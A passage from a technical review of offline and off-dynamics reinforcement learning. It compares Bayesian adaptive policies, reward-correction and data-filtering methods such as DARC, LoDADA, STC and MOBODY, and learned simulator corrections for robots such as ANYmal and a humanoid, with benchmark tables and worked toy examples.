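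The Bayesian policy has a memory and no penalty. It trains on imagined machines whose values of p lie on both sides of 0.5, and learns to try arm 1 briefly before committing to one arm. The stakes can be roughly estimated with a simple rule that pulls arm 1 nine times, stays with it if it paid at least five times, and otherwise goes back to arm 0.

| True p of arm 1 | Always arm 0 | Nine trials, then commit |
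|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 46.4 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 46.4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 68.2 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 90.0 |

The rule loses at most 4.5 on average and can gain as much as 50. If all values of p are equally likely, it earns 60.3, close to the 62.5 that a policy would earn if it knew p. There is little to gain when the logged behaviour is already good. If arm 0 gave a reward of 0.9, knowing p would add only 0.5 over the 100 pulls, and a single trial would lose 0.4. Ni and colleagues also conclude that the Bayesian approach helps most when the logged behaviour is poor.

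The example favours trying arm 1 because it assumes that a bad pull loses little reward and does no lasting damage, and that p is as likely to be above 0.5 as below it. But if experienced operators produced the log, they may have avoided arm 1 because they knew it was bad. A posterior that gives p even odds of being above 0.5 would then be too optimistic.

### Ways to train an adaptive policy

Exact planning over beliefs is intractable for large problems, so practical methods approximate the belief. MAPLE (Xiong-Hui Chen and colleagues, 2021) fits an ensemble of dynamics models to the logged data and uses one of them for each rollout. A recurrent network summarises the history, and the policy receives this summary along with the state, so the policy learns to recognise which model it is in. MAPLE also keeps rollouts short and penalises uncertainty, which limits how far the policy can explore.

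Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, APE-V, represents each possible environment by a value function Q_k, and the belief over environments by a list of weights b_k that add up to 1. It does not use a dynamics model.

1. Take a logged step (s, a, r, s′) and a random set of weights b.
2. Measure how badly each Q_k fits the step, as the squared difference between Q_k(s, b, a) and r + γQ_k(s′, b, a′), where a′ is the policy's next action.
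3. Lower the weights of the value functions that fit badly, which gives new weights b′.
4. Move each Q_k(s, b, a) towards r + γQ_k(s′, b′, a′).
5. Train the policy, which receives both s and b, to choose actions with a high weighted average Σ b_k Q_k.

After deployment, the weights start equal and change by the rule in steps 2 and 3, while the networks stay fixed. Because step 4 uses b′, the policy learns the value of gaining information. APE-V has no model of the next state, so the squared error in step 2 stands in for a true likelihood.

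Simulators make another approach possible because the sampled friction value is available during training. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Ashish Kumar and colleagues published in 2021 for a four-legged robot, trains in two phases. In the first, an encoder compresses privileged parameters such as friction, payload and motor strength into a short vector, and the policy learns to walk with that vector as an extra input. In the second, the policy stays fixed while another network learns to estimate the vector from the robot's recent states and actions. The real robot uses this estimate. The training is simple, but the policy never learns to seek information, because it is always given the vector in the first phase. On the two-armed machine, such a policy would learn to pull the better arm, but not to try arm 1 to find out which arm is better.

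NEUBAY, the 2026 method of Ni and colleagues, comes closest to the Bayesian objective. It works as follows.

1. Fit 100 dynamics models to the log. Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals to a fixed size, limits how far a predicted state can move in one step.
2. Start a rollout from any logged state, together with the real history that led to it.
3. Choose one model at random and keep it for the whole rollout.
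4. Let a recurrent policy act until the episode ends or the models disagree more than they do anywhere on the log.
5. Train the policy and its value network on a mixture of these rollouts and logged trajectories, with no penalty.

Using the same model throughout a rollout gives the policy fixed dynamics to infer. Without layer normalisation, predicted states for the simulated cheetah diverged after about ten steps, far too soon for the method's long rollouts.

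### Where adaptation helps on benchmarks

APE-V did best in tasks designed to contain ambiguity. In one, a policy has 50 steps to leave a room with four doors, and a photograph indicates which one is unlocked. A policy without memory that misclassifies the photograph keeps trying the same locked door. APE-V tries another door, and it often succeeded even when only one value function in its ensemble had identified the correct one. A pessimistic policy often didn't reach any door, because standing still was rated safest when one value function favoured going right and another favoured going up.

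After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V found the exit of unseen mazes 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the pessimistic version. After training on 200, the rates were 31% and 23%. The gains were smaller on D4RL. APE-V scored 90 on Walker2d's medium data, compared with 88 for a pessimistic method with the same base algorithm, but on Hopper's replay data it scored 99 against that method's 102. Ghosh and colleagues think the D4RL logs seldom leave several plausible strategies to choose between.

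Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It had the highest average score on 7 of them, and its lead was statistically significant on 3. The best pessimistic model-based methods had higher average scores than NEUBAY in every group of datasets.

| Group of datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method with a model |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL, simulated walking robots (12) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, the same robots with narrower data (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
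| Robot hand using tools and opening doors (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

MAPLE averaged 61.3 on the first group, below MOPO's 70. NEUBAY's results varied with the dataset roughly as expected from the two-armed machine. It ranked among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of the 7 with mediocre behaviour but moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage.

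Not all of this comes from adaptation. When Ni and colleagues replaced the recurrent policy with one that sees only the current state, the average on the first group fell from 80.1 to 75.8, but on NeoRL it rose from 64.7 to 66.8. In most of these tests the target is the same simulator that produced the log, so the policy may have little to infer after training. Ending rollouts too early lowered scores far more. A stricter limit on disagreement, which cut rollouts short, reduced the average on the first group to 22.5, mostly because the value estimates became much too high. Memory did matter in the mazes. On the four maze datasets where NEUBAY scored at all, it averaged 43.2 with memory and 1.3 without.

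Ni and colleagues also tested restoring the penalty. A strong penalty lowered the average score on the walking robots to 57.4, while weak ones left it almost unchanged. On Hopper's medium data, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, so pessimism still helps on some narrow datasets. They chose the settings for each dataset by running finished policies in the true environment, as most of the competing studies do.

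### Drawing models from a posterior

Two 2026 methods use Bayesian ideas in training but produce policies that act on the current state alone. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PSPO, which fits ten dynamics models and gives each a weight proportional to exp(−βF), where F is the average squared gap between the current value estimates and the values the model implies. The value updates average over the models with these weights. PSPO limits how far each update can move the policy and keeps the policy near a reference based on the logged behaviour, instead of using an uncertainty penalty.

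PSPO averages 91.2 on 18 D4RL datasets and scores best on 13. The next best method in the comparison averages 88.2, and RRPI, a worst-case method, reached 89.1 on a set of the same size. Whether a method averages over its models or plans for the worst of them seems to matter little here, perhaps because both approaches also constrain the policy. Giving all ten models equal weight lowered PSPO's scores by 2% to 68%, depending on the dataset.

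The weights don't measure whether a model is right about the world, however. F compares models with the current value estimates without using any observed next state, so a wrong model that agrees with wrong values keeps its weight. The weights can also become very concentrated. On the cheetah datasets, the effective number of models was between one and two out of ten. The value updates also average over the models at every step, which treats the uncertainty as ordinary randomness, so a policy with memory would have no fixed model to identify.

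*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents PhyB, a method between averaging over models and planning for the worst one. For each state and action, PhyB keeps the k of N models that predict the lowest next value q and weights them by exp(−q/λ). With k = 1, it plans for the worst model in the ensemble. Raising k makes it less cautious and raising N makes it more cautious, so an engineer can adjust its caution more finely than by choosing between the average and the minimum.

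### A test on a robot arm

Training with simulator parameters is the approach tested most directly on hardware. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared policies trained with plain domain randomisation to policies that also receive a context, an estimate of the hidden dynamics computed from recent steps. A robot arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. The simulator varied the box's mass and two friction coefficients, and in a second experiment also its centre of mass. The real tests combined three surfaces with four boxes, with five attempts at each combination, for a total of 60 attempts per policy.

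One estimator learned to predict the true simulator parameters, another learned to produce a summary that helped a second network predict the next state, and a third learned only from the policy's training loss. The table gives average success on the real arm over three training runs.

| Training of the estimator | Box with fixed centre of mass | Box with varying centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
| No estimator, plain randomisation | 69% | 32% |
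| Predict the true parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Help predict the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Lower the policy's loss | 78% | 31% |

Only the estimator trained to predict the next state clearly beat plain randomisation in both experiments. When the centre of mass varied, predicting the true parameters gave a lower return than plain randomisation, −570 against −541. The policy-loss method was unstable, and one of its three runs failed even in simulation. Estimating every parameter may be less useful than summarising how the parameters affect the box.

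The sample is small, and the baseline had no memory. Iannotta and colleagues leave a comparison with recurrent policies to future work. Every policy, including those with context, also did worse on the real arm than in simulation, even though the real boxes weighed 276 to 824 g, within the simulated range of 100 to 1,000 g. In a separate test on a simulated pendulum, they found that estimating from fewer recent steps worked slightly better in most cases. They suggest this is because a policy with a long window has to make its early decisions before it has collected enough steps.

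### When the truth is not among the imagined models

All these methods choose among environments used in training. The delay example shows what can go wrong if the real environment is not one of them. Suppose the engineer's model has no delay and b lies between 0.8 and 1.2. An adaptive policy starts with the guess b = 1, estimates b from what it observes, and sets its gain to 1.2 divided by the estimate.

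On the delayed system, starting from x = 1 with no earlier push, the first push is −1.2 and has no effect yet. The error grows from 1 to 1.2, as it would if the motor did nothing, so the policy estimates b as zero. It clips this estimate to the bottom of its range, 0.8, and raises the gain to 1.5. If the policy keeps that estimate, the oscillation grows by a factor of √1.5, about 1.22, per step, compared with 1.095 without adaptation. After 20 steps, the oscillation is about 58 times its original size, compared with about 6 times without adaptation.

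More data doesn't correct the policy's error. If the policy fits b by least squares to all the steps so far, the fitted value stays below 0.8 however long the run continues, because the fit pairs each movement with the wrong push. The policy therefore keeps acting as if the motor were weak and pushes too hard, while a delayed system needs gentler pushes. An ensemble fitted to the operators' log does no better, because its members all have the same wrong b, so a policy with memory has no differences in b to infer from past steps.

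Bayes' rule compares the models only with each other and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If every model predicts badly, the least bad one still receives most of the weight, so the engineer has to check separately whether the best model predicts well enough.

*Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (Ikemoto, 2025) trains a separate expert policy for each of a few parameter settings. On the real system, it blends the experts' actions, giving more weight to experts whose simulators have predicted recent steps well. The paper explicitly assumes that the form of the dynamics is known, that the only uncertainty is in parameters whose range is known, and that the policy observes the full state without noise.

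In a simulated pendulum with unknown mass and damping, a blend of three expert policies passed a performance threshold at every setting tested. A single policy trained by domain randomisation failed at some settings, even when it received the true parameters. With a rule that discounts old evidence, the blend also coped with abrupt changes in the pendulum. The method's guarantee covers only the prediction error of the weighted simulators, and Ikemoto notes that it doesn't imply that the controlled system is stable.

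His results also show that a policy can succeed without identifying the parameters. Once the pendulum was nearly at rest, damping had no visible effect, and two experts that differed only in damping received almost equal weights. This does no harm while the pendulum stays at rest, but if a disturbance sets it swinging, the policy has to infer the damping again.

### Inference and fine-tuning

All the methods so far keep the network's parameters fixed after training and change only its memory or its belief. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, using rewards from the target environment. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) places two other forms of adaptation between these, in which a policy searches over imagined trajectories before each action or temporarily updates its parameters from a short stretch of new data.

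Inference is fast because training has already prepared the responses, and the policy needs only enough evidence to choose among them. For the same reason, it can't produce a response to an environment unlike any in training. Fine-tuning can, because it learns from real returns. With enough trials on the delayed system, those returns would favour a gain below 1, whatever the model predicted about b. However, some of those trials would make the real machine unstable.

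The starting policy affects how well fine-tuning works. If offline training has reduced the probability of an unusual action almost to zero, the policy will rarely try it, and further training may never reveal that it was good. Ni and colleagues cite evidence from language models that reinforcement learning after the initial training often mainly changes how frequently a model uses behaviours it already has.

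### Adaptive priors and fixed, cautious policies

The same position paper therefore concludes that if a policy will keep interacting with its environment, offline training should aim for an adaptive prior, meaning a starting policy that can remember, explore and correct its own mistakes. Logs that are expensive to collect seldom contain the best behaviour, and the environment may change after logging ends. A pessimistic policy that never leaves the logged actions either can't discover these problems or can't act on them.

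They accept that some caution may still be necessary, and argue that an adaptive policy can avoid risks while it learns. A policy that uses feedback to return to familiar states after a mistake may well be safer than one that repeats the mistake. They also acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely measure improvement after deployment, and propose scoring policies over several consecutive episodes in a range of environments, with memory carried between episodes.

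A fixed policy makes the most sense where a trial can do lasting damage, as with the pump. The Bayesian objective accepts a loss in one possible environment for a larger gain in another, which suits someone who runs many machines better than someone who has one and can't replace it. The objective also averages over a posterior that is hard to check. If an ensemble exaggerates the chance that an untried action is good, the policy will try it on the real system, and the objective doesn't limit the damage to what the engineer would accept.

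Fixed policies are also easier to test. A controller that depends only on the current state gives the same response, or the same probabilities of each response, whenever that state recurs, so an engineer can map its behaviour over the states that matter. An adaptive policy may respond differently to the same state after different histories, and its memory can cause mistakes. In the investment example, the policy trained on fixed drifts reacted slowly when the drift changed.

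An engineer can combine caution with adaptation, for example by allowing exploration only among actions known to be safe, or by adding a penalty to an adaptive method. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical uses of NEUBAY. In their tests, a weak penalty barely lowered scores on the walking robots, but in the mazes even the weakest one they tried cut the average score from 43.2 to 5.0.

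## Using a little data from the target environment

An engineer sometimes has a small log from the target environment, such as a few minutes recorded on the real machine. The log is too short to train a policy on, but a source environment, either a simulator or a similar machine with a large log, can supply more data. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) gave this setting its name. The source and target have the same states, actions and rewards, and differ only in their transition probabilities, P_src(s′ | s, a) and P_tar(s′ | s, a).

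Pooling the two sets of data doesn't work well, because the source data outweighs the target data. Suppose running a pump fast for an hour wears it out 5% of the time in the source and 50% of the time in the target, and the source log is 200 times as long. A model fitted to both logs estimates the chance of wear at about 5.2%, so the policy runs the pump fast.

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with roughly these proportions. For the simulated walking robots, the source data are D4RL's logs, and the target is an altered copy of the robot with a log of only 5,000 steps. The alterations multiply gravity or friction by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5, restrict how far some joints can turn, or resize parts of the body. Other tasks rearrange a maze or shrink the fingers of a robot hand. Lyu and colleagues kept the target logs short because existing offline methods can learn good policies from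 a long target log alone. None of the methods they compared was best across all the shifts.

### Correcting the reward

Eysenbach and colleagues leave the source environment as it is and change the reward. Their algorithm, DARC, tries to make the policy's experience in the source resemble experience in the target. The derivation starts from an ideal distribution over whole trajectories τ, in which a trajectory is likely if the target's dynamics make it likely and its rewards are high:

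p(τ) ∝ p(s₁) × product over steps of P_tar(s′ | s, a) exp(r(s, a))

A policy π that runs in the source produces trajectories with probability

q(τ) = p(s₁) × product over steps of P_src(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

Training minimises KL(q ‖ p), in which the starting probabilities cancel and the logarithm turns the products into sums. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising, in the source, the average of

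sum over steps of [ r(s, a) + Δr − log π(a | s) ], with Δr = log P_tar(s′ | s, a) − log P_src(s′ | s, a)

The term −log π rewards varied actions, as many standard algorithms do. The new term, Δr, is negative for steps that are likely in the source and unlikely in the target, so it penalizes the policy for exploiting them.

Neither probability is known, but two classifiers can estimate their ratio. One looks at (s, a, s′) and estimates the odds that the step came from the target. The other does the same from (s, a) alone. By Bayes' rule,

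log odds from (s, a, s′) = Δr + log odds from (s, a)

so Δr is the difference between the two classifiers' log odds. With only the first classifier, the policy would pay for visiting states that are merely rarer in the target data. Eysenbach and colleagues found that leaving out the second one made results considerably worse.

The correction works well on the control system with the one-step delay if the classifiers receive the previous push as part of the state. Suppose the source has no delay, and both systems have b = 1 and a disturbance of variance 1. On average, Δr is then −½(u(t) − u(t−1))², which is minus the KL divergence between the two systems, so training in the source penalises abrupt changes of push. If we ignore the bonus for varied actions, the best gain for a policy u = −kx drops from 1.2 to 0.76, which is stable on the delayed system. The average x² there is 4.4, compared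 with 5.2 for the operators. But if the classifiers don't receive the previous push, the operators' log looks like a system with b = 0.88 and no delay. The penalty is then tiny, and the gain stays close to 1.2, which is unstable on the delayed system.

In the pump example, the correction Δr is too small to change the policy. With a 5% chance of wear in the source and 50% in the target, Δr is −0.64 for each fast hour the pump survives and +2.30 for the hour in which it wears out, because wear is more likely in the target. The average is −0.49, which lowers the value of always running fast from 13.8 to 10.4. Running slow is worth only 10, so the policy still runs fast and earns 3.6 in the target. The correction's relative strength depends on the units of reward, so multiplying every reward by ten would make it ten times weaker by comparison without changing which policy is best. Later methods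 multiply Δr by an adjustable weight η, and here any η above about 1.1 gives the right choice.

### What DARC assumes

DARC requires that every step possible in the target is also possible in the source. If the source maze has a wall that the target lacks, the best route in the target may pass through the spot the wall blocks in the source, so the policy cannot practise it. The proof that the corrected policy is nearly optimal also assumes that the target's best policy earns about the same return in the source.

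The requirement fails when the source is deterministic. Without disturbances, the immediate and delayed systems produce the same next state only when two successive pushes are equal, so Δr is minus infinity almost everywhere. Eysenbach and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it needs sufficiently random source dynamics, and they suggest adding noise to the source or combining several sources.

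The DARC experiments used three simulated robots with a joint that works in the source and is disabled in the target, and a simulated cheetah with an obstacle behind it that exists only in the target. The obstacle breaks the support assumption, because the cheetah can bounce off it only in the target. DARC still worked, presumably because a good policy runs away from the obstacle. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat a policy trained directly in the target, using between a fifth and a tenth of the target data. Fine-tuning a source-trained policy in the target did as well as DARC on two tasks.

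In another test, a simulated humanoid received no reward. Source episodes always lasted 300 steps, while target episodes ended when the robot fell. DARC learned to stay standing for nearly the whole episode, because continuing after a fall is impossible in the target. In all these experiments, DARC collected target data as it trained, one step for every ten in the source, so the training was not offline.

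### Changes that defeat the correction

The disabled joints and the obstacle are local changes that leave much of the robot's behaviour the same, so the policy can keep to that part. In *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues (2023) tested DARC on a wider range of changes. They trained a policy in the source, used it to record five trajectories in the target (500 to 1,000 steps), and gave the same data to each method. The table shows average returns in the target for five of their eight environments. The Minitaur is a small four-legged robot.

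| Change in the target | Source only | DARC | Random noise on actions | FOOD | Trained in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, gravity | −1,964 | −3,511 | −2,312 | −2,327 | −406 |
| Minitaur, realistic motors | 8.9 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 17.6 | 27.1 |
| Minitaur, broken joint | 7.4 | 12.6 | 7.8 | 16.9 | 20.8 |
| Cheetah, heavier | 3,797 | 4,165 | 7,443 | 4,519 | 11,233 |
| Cheetah, friction | 1,427 | 3,302 | 6,277 | 3,289 | 9,455 |

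DARC helped with the broken joint and with friction. On the pendulum and on the Minitaur with realistic motors, it did much worse than training without the target data. Daoudi and colleagues suggest that DARC's correction keeps the policy out of regions where the two environments differ, which doesn't help when they differ slightly everywhere.

Their own method, FOOD, keeps the source reward and adds a penalty for trajectories unlike those recorded in the target. It estimates the penalty with a technique from imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to tell the policy's steps from the recorded ones. Across all eight environments, FOOD closed a median of 36% of the gap between training only in the source and training in the target, compared with 4% for DARC. But FOOD isn't reliable either. On the pendulum it did worse than source-only training unless it compared only the states visited,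 and that version scored −485. On the two cheetah tasks, adding random noise to the actions during training, which needs no target data, easily beat both methods.

DARA, published in 2022, is the offline version of DARC. Its classifiers train on the two fixed logs, and each source reward becomes r + ηΔr. *MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested DARA on 32 ODRL tasks with changed gravity or friction. It averaged 27.8 on a scale where 100 is an expert in the target environment, while IQL, a standard offline method, averaged 28.2 when trained on the pooled logs. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) reports almost the same averages. However, many of the individual scores that one paper lists under IQL appear under DARA in the other, so one paper must have mislabelled them. Either way, the correction makes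 almost no difference to the average score on these tasks.

In *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026), Yan, Lyu and colleagues think that 5,000 steps from the target environment are too few to train reliable classifiers.

### Choosing which source steps to keep

Another response is to drop the source steps that don't fit the target, or give them less weight. Xia and colleagues' method, LoDADA, does both, region by region:

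1. Group the next states in the target log into clusters, typically 30 or 50, and assign each source step to the nearest cluster. Discard source steps that are far from all of them.
2. In each cluster, train a classifier to tell source from target by the state and action. If similar next states follow from different states and actions, the dynamics differ there.
3. Keep 90% of the source steps in the clusters with the smallest estimated difference, 80% in the middle group and 70% in the clusters with the largest.
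4. Train a policy on the target log and the remaining source steps, with more weight on source steps that fit the target well. Penalise actions that the target log's own policy would be unlikely to take.

LoDADA averaged 37.7 on the 32 gravity and friction tasks. OTDF, an earlier method that compares individual steps instead of regions, averaged 31.5 and takes much more computation. Without the penalty in step 4, LoDADA did poorly on a test with the one-legged Hopper, so staying close to the target log's behaviour accounts for part of its success. The method still performed well when Xia and colleagues removed up to half of the target data, but did worse with only 500 to 1,000 steps of it.

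### Changing the source steps

Discarding steps wastes data, so Yan and colleagues rewrite them instead. Suppose a push moves the system only 80% as far in the target (b = 0.8) as in the source (b = 1). A source step in which a push of −1 moved x by −1 is wrong for the target, but relabeling the push as −1.25 makes it right. Their method, selective transition correction (STC), does this with networks fitted to the target log. An inverse model predicts which action leads from s to s′ in the target, and that action replaces the one in the source step. A reward model adjusts the reward to match the new action. A forward model then predicts the next state from the old action and from the new one, and STC accepts the new action only if it reduces the prediction error enough.

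This works only if the target log contains varied actions. If the operators always push with u = −0.36x, the inverse model can predict every push from x alone, so it learns nothing about what a push does.

Guo and colleagues learn the target's dynamics from both logs. Their method, MOBODY, predicts the next state as

s′ = D( E(s) + A(E(s), a) )

where the encoder E turns the state into an internal representation and the decoder D turns the result back into a state. Both logs train E and D, but the action network A has separate versions for the source and the target. The million source steps teach what the environments have in common, and the 5,000 target steps only need to teach how actions work in the target. For the control system, this is like learning the growth factor of 1.2 from the source and estimating only b from the target.

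MOBODY then follows MOPO, generating rollouts in the target model and penalizing ensemble disagreement. The policy trains on these rollouts, the target log, and the source log with DARA's rewards. It also imitates the logged actions, mainly where their estimated value in the target is high. The table compares the approaches on the 32 gravity and friction tasks, each with 5,000 target steps and a million source steps.

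| Treatment of the source data | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the logs | IQL | 28 |
| Pool the logs and fit one dynamics model | MOPO | 28 |
| Correct the rewards | DARA | 28 |
| Discard steps unlike the target's | OTDF | 31 |
| Discard and reweight by region | LoDADA | 38 |
| Learn the target's dynamics from both logs | MOBODY | 45 |

MOBODY's lead comes partly from its dynamics model and partly from giving logged actions different weights when imitating them. On the 16 tasks with two of the robots, MOBODY averaged 38.7. Replacing its model with one fitted to the target log alone lowered the average to 25.1. Keeping the model but imitating all logged actions equally lowered it to 23.9.

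All these scores are modest. The policies that collected the target logs performed about half as well as an expert, so MOBODY roughly matches them and the other methods do worse. On Hopper with gravity five times as strong, every method scored below 10. Daoudi and colleagues also note that nobody has an accurate way to choose a method's settings from so little target data.

### Changed numbers and changed forms

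Gravity and friction are each a single number in a simulator. Limb lengths can be adjustable numbers too, but if an engineer adjusts only gravity and friction, no setting can reproduce a shorter leg, so a different body is a structural mismatch. Yan and colleagues tested both kinds of change, with twelve combinations of robot and source log for each. The table shows the average scores.

| Method | Gravity | Body shape |
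|---|---|---|
| IQL on the pooled logs | 22.0 | 34.5 |
| DARA | 22.2 | 33.7 |
| OTDF | 32.0 | 36.1 |
| STC | 38.5 | 48.6 |

Filtering individual steps helped much more with changes in gravity than with changes in body shape, while STC helped with both. STC's gains on body shape came almost entirely from the Hopper and Walker2d robots. On the cheetah with a changed body, it scored below the pooled logs for two of the three source logs. LoDADA's margin over the next best method was larger for body shape (33%) than for gravity and friction (15.5%). Guo and colleagues tested only gravity and friction, so MOBODY's lead may not hold when body shape changes.

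More target data can reverse the ranking. When the target data increased from 5,000 to 100,000 steps, IQL's score on Walker2d with a changed body, using the pooled logs, rose from 32 to 76 and overtook STC's, which rose from 57 to 67. On Hopper with changed gravity, STC's score rose from 43 to 66 and was still the best.

The benchmark's changes of form are mild, because the state still contains everything that determines the next state. A delay is harder to handle because the next position then depends on the previous push, so STC can't repair a source step by relabelling the current one. MOBODY's target model couldn't represent this dependence either, since it doesn't receive the previous push. The Minitaur task comes closest to testing a change in the equations. Its source simulator assumes that motor torque is proportional to current, while the target uses an accurate nonlinear relation.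 On that task, DARC did worse than ignoring the target data, and FOOD closed about half the gap.

### How much target data the source can save

Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, asked when source data provably reduce the target data a learner needs. Their learner has a source log and can also explore the target, so it is better off than an offline one. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the acceptable shortfall in return. Without source data, the best algorithms need on the order of

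H³SA / ε²

steps in the target. Qu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, source data can't improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if the two environments are very similar. With 20-step episodes and ε = 0.01, a difference of about 0.1% in the transition probabilities is already enough. A small difference can determine which action is better, and only target data can reveal it.

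The result changes if each state-action pair either has identical dynamics in both environments or differs by at least β in total variation. A learner that knows β can then proceed in two stages. It explores the target until it has found the set B of pairs that differ, and then collects precise data only for those, relying on the source log for the rest. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes

H³|B| / ε² + H²S²A / (σβ)²

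target steps, where σ measures how easily a policy can reach the least accessible pair. The second term doesn't depend on ε, so when the engineer wants high precision, the saving is roughly the share of pairs that stayed the same. Qu and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 16 states and 4 actions, where three states in the target trap the agent. If only those states differ, B contains 12 of the 64 pairs, and the requirement falls by up to a factor of five. The learner found the best policy after about a million target steps, well ahead of one without source data.

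The theory fits DARC's success with broken joints and obstacles, which leave many state-action pairs unchanged. If gravity changes, nearly every pair changes and the formula gives no saving. MOBODY's and STC's gains on gravity must come from the fact that one pair's dynamics carry information about another's, which the theory leaves out. An engineer who knows that only b has changed can estimate it from a few dozen varied pushes and apply the estimate in every state.

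### When the target changes again

A policy fitted to a small target log may also be fragile if the target environment later changes. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, 2025) trained a Hopper policy with an earlier filtering method on full-size logs from both environments, then restricted the target robot's joints. The score fell by 41% with medium restrictions and by 72% with hard ones. The losses were larger at every level when they used only a tenth of the target log.

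DROCO combines source data with worst-case planning. It fits an ensemble of dynamics models to the target data. When it updates the value for a source step, it uses the lowest value among the next states that the ensemble predicts, while target steps get an ordinary update. A coefficient β scales the resulting penalty. Values of 1 or less worked best on most tasks, which suggests that the full worst case is usually too cautious.

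On 16 tasks where the source robot's joints had a restricted range and the target's did not, DROCO averaged 69, compared with 61 for OTDF and 58 for IQL on the pooled logs. Its advantage grew when the target changed after training. On the cheetah's expert data, in the unchanged target, OTDF scored 80 and DROCO scored 67. With mild joint restrictions, DROCO still scored 54, while OTDF lost more than half its score. When the body shape changed mildly instead, which DROCO's source data didn't cover, DROCO lost 42% and OTDF lost 62%.

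## Where the model's structure comes from

A small log from the target environment can correct a wrong parameter value, but it can't make a model represent something its form leaves out. The form can come from equations an engineer writes, from such equations with a correction learned from data, or from a general neural network that learns everything from data.

| Source of structure | Structural errors it removes | Structural errors it invites |
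|---|---|---|
| Physics written by hand | Impossible predictions far from the data | Whatever the equations omit, such as bending, motor lag and soft contact |
| Physics with a learned correction | Omissions that affect the logged steps | Corrections that fail outside the log or lack an input they need |
| General network | Wrong assumptions about the form of the dynamics | Impossible events where data are thin, and the operators' habits mistaken for physics |

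### Physics written by hand

An engineer who writes 1.2x(t) into the control model gets the growth of the error right in every state, including states that don't appear in any log. But any effect the equations omit is also missing in every state, and robot simulators omit a lot. Aljalbout and colleagues describe contact as a key source of error. Real surfaces deform under pressure, and their friction changes with sliding speed. To save computation, simulators usually replace the contact area with a few points or springs, which can produce forces that don't exist in reality and grasps that slip.

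Most simulators also model a motor as delivering the commanded torque at once. A real motor lags behind the command, and its gears add play and further delay. The manufacturer's firmware sits between the policy and the motor and may smooth the commands, limit how fast they change or cap the current. Vendors rarely give access to this firmware, so the engineer often can't write equations for it, and adjusting the simulated mass or friction can't reproduce its filtering.

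### Learning only the missing part

Engineers can keep the equations they trust and learn the rest. The learned part can adjust the state the simulator predicts, alter the action before the simulator applies it, or replace the simulator's model of one component, such as the motors.

*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) replaced the motors of ANYmal, the four-legged robot that Li and colleagues later used to test uncertainty penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) sets out the method in four steps:

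1. Write a simulator of the robot's rigid links from standard physics.
2. Record the real motors, and train an "actuator network" to predict the torque that results from each command.
3. Put the network into the simulator in place of the motor equations, and train a policy there.
4. Run the policy on the real robot.

The combined simulator computed nearly 500,000 steps per second, about a thousand times faster than real time. One of the resulting policies beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25%, and another got the robot back on its feet after a fall. The network can learn the effects of motor lag and firmware filters without an explicit description of them. It also needs less varied data than a model of the whole robot, since a single joint has far fewer possible states. However, the simulator still treats the robot's links as rigid and takes its contact model from the equations.

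To apply this method to the control system, the engineer would record the push that actually acts at each step, along with the last few commands. A network fitted to those records would learn that each push equals the previous command, and the simulator would keep its correct growth factor of 1.2. But the engineer has to be able to measure the push. The equivalent on a robot is joint torque, which many widely used robots can't measure.

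### Correcting the actions of a humanoid

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, avoid the need for torque measurements by comparing only the robot's movements. They work with the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 m tall, and teach it athletic motions taken from videos of people:

1. Train a policy in an ordinary simulator to imitate each motion.
2. Run the policies on the real robot, and record its positions, speeds and actions with motion capture and onboard sensors.
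3. Start the simulator from a recorded real state and apply the recorded action plus a correction, which a second network chooses from the state and action. Reward this network when the simulated robot ends up where the real one did, and penalise large corrections.
4. Freeze the correction network, build it into the simulator, and continue training the original policy there.
5. Run the retrained policy on the robot without the correction.

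The control system shows why step 5 leaves out the correction. Suppose b is 1 in the simulator and 0.8 in reality. The network learns to weaken every push by 20%, so the simulator responds as weakly as the real system. Retraining raises the gain from 1.2 to 1.5, which is right for the real system. Applying the correction there too would weaken the pushes twice.

Gao and colleagues first tested the method between simulators, using one in place of the real environment. They recorded actions in that simulator, replayed them in another, and measured how far the simulated body drifted from the recording.

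| Treatment of the training simulator | Error after 0.25 s | Error after 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 mm | 80.8 mm |
| Fitted masses, centre of mass and joint gains | 19.4 mm | 77.6 mm |
| Learned correction to the predicted state | 24.4 mm | 68.1 mm |
| Learned correction to the action | 19.9 mm | 37.9 mm |

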